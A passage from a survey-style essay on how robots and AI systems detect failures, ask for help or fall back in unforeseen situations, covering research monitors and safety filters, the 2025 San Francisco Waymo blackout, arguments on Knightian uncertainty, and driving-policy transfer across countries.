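The Sentinel and FIPER results come closest to testing monitors on failures that no one had in mind. Neither monitor learned from failed runs, so every failure in the tests was new to it. However, the researchers chose the changes that caused the failures, such as a larger box or a moved chair. They also had a general idea of how a failing policy behaves, and Agia accepts that erratic behaviour and lack of progress may not cover every case. For example, a gripper that squeezes a glass too hard could follow a steady plan and seem to make progress until the glass breaks. FIPER would probably miss a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene, because only one of the two signs it requires would appear.

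SAFE was tested on tasks held out of training, but many of the failures were familiar, such as missed grasps, dropped objects and poor insertions. The main ReAP tests used the same tasks as training, so they cover new instances of known failures. SAFECAST was tested on new scenes, but many of the changes, such as clutter and extra objects, were of the same kinds as in its training scenes.

Liu and colleagues also tried ReAP with OpenVLA on three tasks left out of its training. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 in the main test, even though they calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of the new tasks. SAFE scored 0.65 and FIPER 0.60. A monitor that needs no examples of failure therefore doesn't necessarily work better on a new task, because it still has to learn what success looks like.

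None of these tests included anything like a child picking up a delivery robot and carrying it into a garden. Sentinel's vision-language model might have the best chance of recognising this situation, because it learned about children and gardens from data unrelated to robots, but at GPT-4o's average speed it would take 14 seconds to respond.

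## Asking for help, stopping, or switching to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safer alternative to its planned action. It can ask a person, stop, or hand control to a simpler program, but each option has requirements that may not be met. Asking requires a person who is free, can see enough of the scene to judge it, and answers in time. Stopping requires a place where standing still is safe, such as a pavement rather than a tram track. A fallback controller has to work in the conditions that made the main one fail. A delivery robot whose camera is unreliable in snow might drive home slowly using laser range measurements, but not if the snow makes the laser unreliable too.

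The options also depend on each other. A robot usually stands still while it waits for an answer, so asking is no safer than stopping.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

KnowNo, a system from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gives a robot a rule for when to ask. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo then works in four steps:

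1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter. Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences, whose probabilities shrink with every extra word.
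3. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using 400 labelled examples.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask for help when the model gave the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35. If the instruction named the plastic bowl and the model gave that option 0.9, the robot would act without asking.

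If the person always answers correctly and the robot can always carry out the chosen action, the robot fails only when the set leaves out the correct option, so the coverage guarantee also applies to the robot's success rate. In a task with three independent steps, sets with 85% coverage at each step would include the correct option at every step only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. The resulting threshold keeps the correct option at every step in at least 85% of tasks.

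In simulated tests with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer to its 85% target than the other methods did. Ren and colleagues also tried it on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and a mobile robot put away or disposed of things in an office kitchen:

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
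| Sorting food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate at sorting food, but the robot needed a person in nearly every trial. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less. A simpler method adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. To achieve the same rate of correct plans, it required asking even more often, at 72% of sorting steps and in 81% of kitchen trials.

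The robot also asks for help more often when its language model is poor, because conformal prediction makes up for the model's errors with more questions. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time in the kitchen test, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases.

### Telling an unclear request from a missing skill

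In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan for 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, and asking a person which bowl to pick up does not help if the gripper keeps dropping both bowls.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this with a system called UPS. It samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy and uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, to estimate what the cameras would see after each one. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words. A second one then gives a probability to each distinct description and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction keeps the plausible options. The robot's response depends on what remains:

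- If a single movement is left, the robot carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks what the person wants.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls, and later trains on the corrections.

The second model tends to be overconfident when all ten movements lead to the same outcome. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" and every movement ends at the right-hand hole, the model is likely to approve one of them. UPS therefore has the model first list what the person might mean. If the model estimates a 10% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 10%.

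Yuan and colleagues tested this on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, the original policy succeeded in 35% of trials and an uncalibrated version of the checking step in 50%. UPS raised success to 65% by asking questions, and to 80% after training on the corrections. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 65% is three trials. After the extra training, the robot never declined a task, because it no longer recognised the cases it still couldn't handle, and it acted wrongly in four ambiguous trials instead of two.

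People had to intervene for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several networks disagreed about the movement. Disagreement is a poor reason to call someone if every proposed movement would work. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human effort, which probably understates the burden of interrupting somebody. They also assumed that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them were correct.

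### Overriding a policy before it reaches unfamiliar ground

A robot that is about to topple a stack of blocks has no time to ask for help. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that look dangerous with a fallback action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter that also uses the fallback when its world model's predictions are uncertain.

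The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts the next list, z′, for any action. A classifier gives each z a safety score ℓ(z), which is negative if the robot has failed. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter then learns a value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

V is the lowest safety score that the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, the world model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter allows a proposed action if V(z′) is above a small margin. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest V.

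A filter of this kind can be badly wrong where the world model has no data. In one example, a simulated car drove towards a hazard that was missing from the training data. As the car entered the hazard, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next z and measured their disagreement, u. They then replaced the safety score with

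min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the largest disagreement that the filter accepts. If ε is 2, u is 3 and κ is 1, the score is −1 however safe the predicted scene looks. The filter therefore treats any outcome it can't predict as a failure, which is an extreme form of planning for the worst case.

The team set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on familiar runs. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangers it misses. In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% after the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

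In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Each method had 1,000 trials:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting random noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

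UNISafe halved the failure rate to one trial in five. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but the arm paused so often that it completed fewer tasks than with no filter. A filter that avoids random noise will keep blocking actions that the robot has practised many times.

The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 sequences of movements that had knocked the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did.

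UNISafe steers the robot away from unfamiliar states. It assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. If the robot enters an unfamiliar state anyway, the fallback is also unreliable, because the filter chooses it using the same world model.

### Robotaxis in the dark

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 tested all three responses on public roads. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across the city, where the robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopping abruptly at dark signals, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

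The cars' fallback rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo (2025) reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that its cars wait until someone answers, which normally happens promptly.

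According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the company's data showed 1,593 stoppages. Some cars stopped more than once, but some accounts reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

Many cars did ask for help in the same few hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the cars had coped well at first, but that requests had built up during the evening and overloaded the system. Tesla (2026), a competitor, says in its own filing that Waymo conceded that the requests had exceeded its capacity to answer them. Waymo had about 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, KQED (2026) reports in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

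City staff trying to get the cars moved also faced delays. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

### Why a queue that usually works can collapse

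A company can serve a large fleet with a small staff if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help about once every 100 minutes, and each request takes an operator one minute. On average, about eight requests are in progress at once. If the requests are independent, 20 operators can handle them all more than 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask for help after every five minutes of driving. The 20 operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to serve all 800 cars once. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for five minutes, waits 34 minutes for an operator and spends one minute being helped. These figures are invented, but they show how operators who have ample spare capacity on an ordinary day can be too few in a power cut, leaving most of the fleet stopped.

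The requests are correlated because the cars run the same software and have met the same problem. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this, since each of the 800 cars behaves well if it pauses at a dark signal and gets an answer ten seconds later.

An event that leaves robotaxis needing help can also cut them off from the people they need to ask. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) notes that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and that hundreds of stalled cars could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire.

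A fleet could ask for help less often as the queue grows. Suppose a collision is a loss of 1,000 units, an operator's answer would prevent it, and asking means a loss of 5 units plus 2 for every minute the car stands still. With a one-minute delay, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above 0.7%. With a 35-minute delay, the threshold rises to 7.5%. The cars would then take larger risks in an emergency, which may be hard to defend to the public, but a stalled car can also lead to deaths if it blocks an ambulance. A calibrated threshold such as KnowNo's does not depend on the queue.

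### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. Three days after the power cut, it announced a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. With the update, the cars ask for confirmation less often and instead use the fallback rule they already had. That seems reasonable given the 7,000 successful crossings, although a remote worker had approved some of them.

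By the March hearing, Waymo had installed the update, revised its plans for power cuts, trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency. It said it could bring in more staff during major incidents, but it would not say how many it had hired or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. It also declined to promise that its software would follow the fire department's notices to avoid an area. From July 2026, a state law required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

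Even where waiting is safe at first, it may not stay safe. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that cars idling in holiday gridlock that July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for stricter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

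In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it stopped all service in the city before more storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Waymo made these pauses because of flooding and storms, so they don't show whether the update for power cuts works.

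Stopping the whole fleet in advance solves the problem of where to stop, because the cars can wait in their depots. But it leaves passengers without a ride. It also works only for hazards that somebody can forecast, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

### When caution makes things worse

Intervening can do harm even when nobody has to wait. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) tested ways of deciding when to interrupt a language-model agent to give it guidance. On AppWorld, one of the task sets, interrupting every run improved the results of an agent based on Google's Gemma but lowered the score of one based on Qwen by 9.9 points. The paper's own method interrupts only when it predicts a benefit. When the researchers made it interrupt every run, its gain shrank in nine of twelve settings, presumably because some of the runs were already going well.

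Frequent requests can also tire the people who answer them. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly, which is optimistic when the robot consults someone in most trials. Suppose the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks, as it did in the kitchen, and the person answers one question in five by picking at random between two options. The success rate would then fall by up to 7 percentage points, and the cause could not be found from the robot's calibration data.

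False alarms cause a similar problem. Some failure monitors, including the one in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), limit the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. But when failures are rare, most alarms can still be false, and staff may reasonably stop checking many of them. If a monitor detects 95% of failures but people check only half of its alarms, they will respond to fewer than half of the failures. They would respond to more with a monitor that detects only 70% but raises so few false alarms that they check every one.

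## Preparing for situations no one modelled

Monitors, fallbacks and remote operators limit the damage when a robot meets a situation its designers didn't model, but they don't make the robot itself better at handling it. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning has largely neglected the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

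Living things can serve as a standard of comparison for machines that face situations no one modelled. Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although their ancestors had never lived there, they spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

### How optimising for one world can make a robot brittle

Lehman and colleagues direct most of their criticism at reinforcement learning and the MDPs behind it. The usual set-up assumes that the robot will work in the same world it trained in, and that this world will not change. It also divides experience into episodes, such as single deliveries, and treats each as independent. A robot that strains its motors to arrive two seconds earlier gains a little in every episode, but the wear that builds up over a year never affects its reward.

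Discounting similarly hides distant harm. If a robot makes one decision per second with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 units ten minutes from now counts as only about 2.4.

Under these assumptions, better optimisation can make a system more fragile. An airliner that carries just enough fuel for its route has a slight advantage on an ordinary day, but spare fuel helps in many emergencies, including ones that nobody has listed. Training without emergencies rewards an optimiser for removing the spare fuel. Lehman and colleagues see the same pattern in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when financial models were built on the assumption that large numbers of risky loans would not default together. These examples show that hard optimisation can backfire, but not how often it does, and Lehman and colleagues do not test the argument with an experiment.

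The standard remedies still depend on what engineers anticipate. To use a robust MDP, they have to specify which probabilities might vary and by how much. In meta-learning, they train a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, but they usually draw all the tasks from one fixed collection. The system then does best by identifying which familiar kind of task it faces and applying a solution it learned earlier.

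Designers also can't rely on a network's ability to generalise. Suppose a network has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. If a new species has a cap similar to the edible ones, the network will probably classify it as edible, while a sensible forager would leave it alone. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the mushroom, but someone would still have to decide what the system does next.

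Lehman and colleagues also point out that engineers usually train one agent and then deploy many copies of it. Hundreds of self-driving cars could all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. They wrote this eleven months before the San Francisco power cut, so engineers could have foreseen this general kind of failure, though not the substation fire.

### Diversify and filter

Lehman and colleagues call the dominant approach "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect as many situations as they can, add others they imagine, train a single policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. The alternative is "diversify-and-filter". A process keeps producing different designs, and events eliminate the ones that can't handle them. Evolution, science and competitive markets largely work this way.

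"Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning" attributes evolution's robustness to four conditions that reinforce each other. Organisms can vary in almost unlimited ways, including in how they learn. Lineages keep diversifying, so each is in effect a different bet on the future. Each new adaptation creates new situations for other species by changing their surroundings. Lineages that can't cope die out, however long they have lasted. Some surviving strategies are very crude. Toads, for example, try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, a rule that also works for animals no toad has met before.

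Suppose a company builds 1,000 varied robots. Half of them survive any given surprise with probability 0.5, and the other half with probability 0.1. After three surprises, the company has lost about 937 robots. Nearly all of the remaining 63 are the sturdier kind, and their average chance of surviving the next surprise is about 50%, compared with 30% at the start. This improvement depends on past surprises being at least somewhat similar to future ones. Trilobites, for example, lasted for over 200 million years before they died out under pressure from newer predators such as early jawed fish.

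The comparison with evolution makes living things look somewhat more robust than they are, because people notice the species that thrive on a new continent but rarely the ones that die on arrival. Evolution's robustness also belongs mainly to lineages and to life as a whole, which can lose most of their members and recover, whereas a carmaker needs each car to be safe. The carmaker could weed out unsafe designs in simulation, where failures are harmless, but then somebody has to supply the unexpected situations.

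### Turning the idea into algorithms

Lehman and colleagues suggest several ways to bring diversity and filtering into machine learning. They do not recommend simply switching to evolutionary algorithms, because most of these search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and their populations soon become uniform.

One way to prepare is to keep several different policies. SMERL finds many solutions to the same ordinary task, and engineers could discard those that fail on unusual test cases. A delivery robot might learn to reach a house by the main road, by an alley and across a park. If roadworks made the main-road policy useless, one of the others might still work.

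Another approach is open-ended task generation, in which an algorithm such as POET keeps generating new problems and training agents to solve them. Such methods have improved generalisation in some tasks, but not to entirely new kinds of change. Artificial life research goes further by simulating whole worlds in which creatures compete and evolve, but nobody has yet built one that keeps producing novelty as life on Earth has.

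Language models could also propose rare but realistic situations and write them into a simulator. Lehman and colleagues concede that training on these would still be anticipate-and-train, with a language model's help. They also suggest ordering training data by date, which seems closer to a real filter because competing models would face events that came later than those they had learned from and that nobody had chosen as a test. As of January 2025, they knew of no work that had used open-endedness to tackle Knightian uncertainty directly, so these are research directions, not yet working solutions.

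A more modest goal is to build a robot that can detect when its problem is badly framed. Such a robot could store several MDPs with different states, actions and rewards, and switch to another when its observations contradict the one in use.

If a child carries the delivery robot into a garden, the robot's street model no longer helps. A cruder model might have only two states, "on my route" and "somewhere else", and two actions, "keep still" and "call the depot". It still gives the robot something reasonable to do, even though it doesn't represent gardens or children. The designers have to write this model in advance, but it can cover many events they never listed. It fails when neither action is right, for example if the child puts the robot down on a tram track.

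### Games whose rules change without notice

To find out whether these methods work, researchers need tests that surprise the system. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes games in which the rules, rewards, available actions and observations can change abruptly at any time. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. A policy that depends on the old rules would become useless, and the player would have to notice the change and adapt.

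The proposed benchmark has two levels. At the first, an agent that has learned standard chess would face variants such as Chess960, which randomises the starting position, or boards of a different size. At the second, an agent trained on such variants would have to play poker or backgammon with only five to ten demonstration games and no model of the rules to search with.

This proposal includes no results from any agent, and the benchmark is less demanding than the definition. The agent gets demonstrations of each new game, so it can tell that something has changed, and the benchmark tests how quickly it learns more than whether it notices the change. The designers also choose the new games, so the change can be unforeseen for the agent only until developers add those games to its training.

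### The case for broad training

Broad training data includes many situations that the designers of a narrow system did not foresee. The delivery robot's classifier has no label for a horse, but a model trained on images and text from across the internet has learned from thousands of examples. Lehman and colleagues accept that such models are useful in many open-ended settings, and that with enough varied data, much everyday work may not require the ability to handle true novelty.

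General models can also reason about a situation when it arises. If a robot with such a model sees a garden and a child's face while its wheels touch nothing, it might infer that somebody has picked it up. AI has also found mathematics that was not in its training data, including a formally verified result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites this result as an example of recent progress. This is strong evidence that large models do more than repeat familiar solutions. However, mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check each proof, while a robot in a strange place may be unable to check its conclusion before acting on it.

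Lehman and colleagues doubt that reasoning is enough, because a system can reason at length while ignoring what it doesn't know. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) offers some support. Bogdan asked seven language models for 7,875 responses, with instructions to reason briefly, at length or not at all. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26) on one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, open-ended dilemmas and strategic problems, but not on matched questions with definite answers.

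The result is weaker for the two frontier models, which showed an effect in the same direction but not a decisive one. The two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite one. "Accuracy" is also hard to define for a dilemma with no agreed answer.

Broad training may not make unfamiliar situations rare enough. Suppose it reduces their frequency from one in every 1,000 hours of driving to one in every 100,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would still encounter one about every three days. People also create unfamiliar situations deliberately. Those who want to misuse a language model look for prompts that its developers did not anticipate, so more training data changes which prompts they try.

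### Moving a driving system to another country

As a test case, Lehman and colleagues considered using a driving policy trained only in the US to drive in the UK with no further training, which they wrote seemed "exceedingly ambitious". People do this when they hire a car abroad, though with some discomfort.

The London company Wayve was already trying the reverse. It had begun to expand into the US in October 2024, and UKTN (2025) reported the following March that its system had matched its British performance after training on 500 hours of American driving. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives more detail about this and a later move to Germany:

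| Move | Local training data | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| UK to US | None | Lagged behind the UK |
| UK to US | 100 hours | 5 times better |
| UK to US | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | 40 times better, close to UK level |
| UK and US to Germany | None | 3 times better than in the first US test |

These are a company's own results, and the reports don't define the measure of performance. If the 40-fold gain is measured from the first American test, the system without local data performed at about a fortieth of its level eight weeks later. That supports Lehman and colleagues' doubts about moving a policy without preparation. But 500 hours is not much data, so the gap was much easier to close than their example suggests.

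The German result suggests that variety helps, although the American data had also taught the system to drive on the right, as Germans do. Under the same assumption about the measure, the system's first performance in Germany was still less than a tenth of its final American level.

According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the company then took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. Wayve had only sparse data from partners for 47% of the cities, and none for 14%, or about 13 cities. Human supervisors were present throughout the more than 10,000 hours of driving, but the post doesn't report how often they took over.

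By 2026, Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of its investors. But its model had learned from data covering more than 70 countries, so a new city seldom meant a new driving culture. The results are therefore good evidence for broad training but weak evidence of how the model would handle situations unlike its training data.

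Waymo has moved in the direction Lehman and colleagues described, but with a lot of preparation. Leggett (2026) reports that its staff began driving cars manually in London in December 2025. Waymo (2026) says that they drove tens of thousands of miles, that it used this driving to train its software in a simulated London, and that it also tested the cars on a closed course. In April 2026, the software began driving on London's streets with trained specialists behind the wheel. The London mileage was less than 0.1% of the 170 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven autonomously in the US.

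Waymo's chief product officer told Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, that sirens and the meaning of flashing lights differ between cities, and that the company had spent months working with the emergency services. In an unusual scene, the car can query a remote operator about whether the person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so. Waymo also planned to start its service with a few cars in a small area.

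Uber and Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026. A photograph the Associated Press published with *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. London is Wayve's home city, so the launch provides little evidence of how well the company's system transfers to other cities.

None of these cases exactly tests how a US-only policy would drive in the UK with no local preparation. That test also has less to do with Knightian uncertainty than it might seem, because engineers already know that British traffic keeps left. American tourists usually know this before they land, so a fairer comparison with people would let the system read the British rules of the road first. Even then, the test would mostly measure how well a system handles a known distribution shift, rather than an event nobody had thought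 of.

### Strong models and easy questions

Unexpected weaknesses also turn up in models that do very well on hard tasks. Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times.

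The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

One wrong answer among a model's 24 for a family lowers its stricter score for that family to one third. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. The gap between the two scores is therefore partly due to small error rates compounding over many answers, but that compounding matters for a robot that has to identify objects thousands of times a day.

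About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. This error matters most here because it amounts to treating a new situation as an old one.

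Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same items. In one family of spatial reasoning items, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Using a second company's model to check the first may therefore protect a robot less than it seems to.

On the original exam questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, and the best models did better on a single try, so the exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. But people and models found different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Counting objects was one of the tasks people did best, but models struggled with it. Someone who judges a model by the usual signs of human competence can therefore be badly wrong about where it will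 fail.

The exam also does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. It includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and its categories are based partly on mistakes people had posted on social media. Keeping 432 of the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them but does not add new kinds of question.

A fixed test contains only what its makers thought of. The failures it reveals may surprise users, but each is a wrong answer to a question that somebody wrote and could mark. A perfect score would show that a model no longer made these mistakes, but not that it could handle a situation missing from the test.

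Kelly and colleagues recommend refreshing such tests continually. A stricter approach would be to freeze a system and test it on later events, so that even the test's designers could not know its contents in advance. Incident records from robot fleets already contain such events, but only after the failures have happened.
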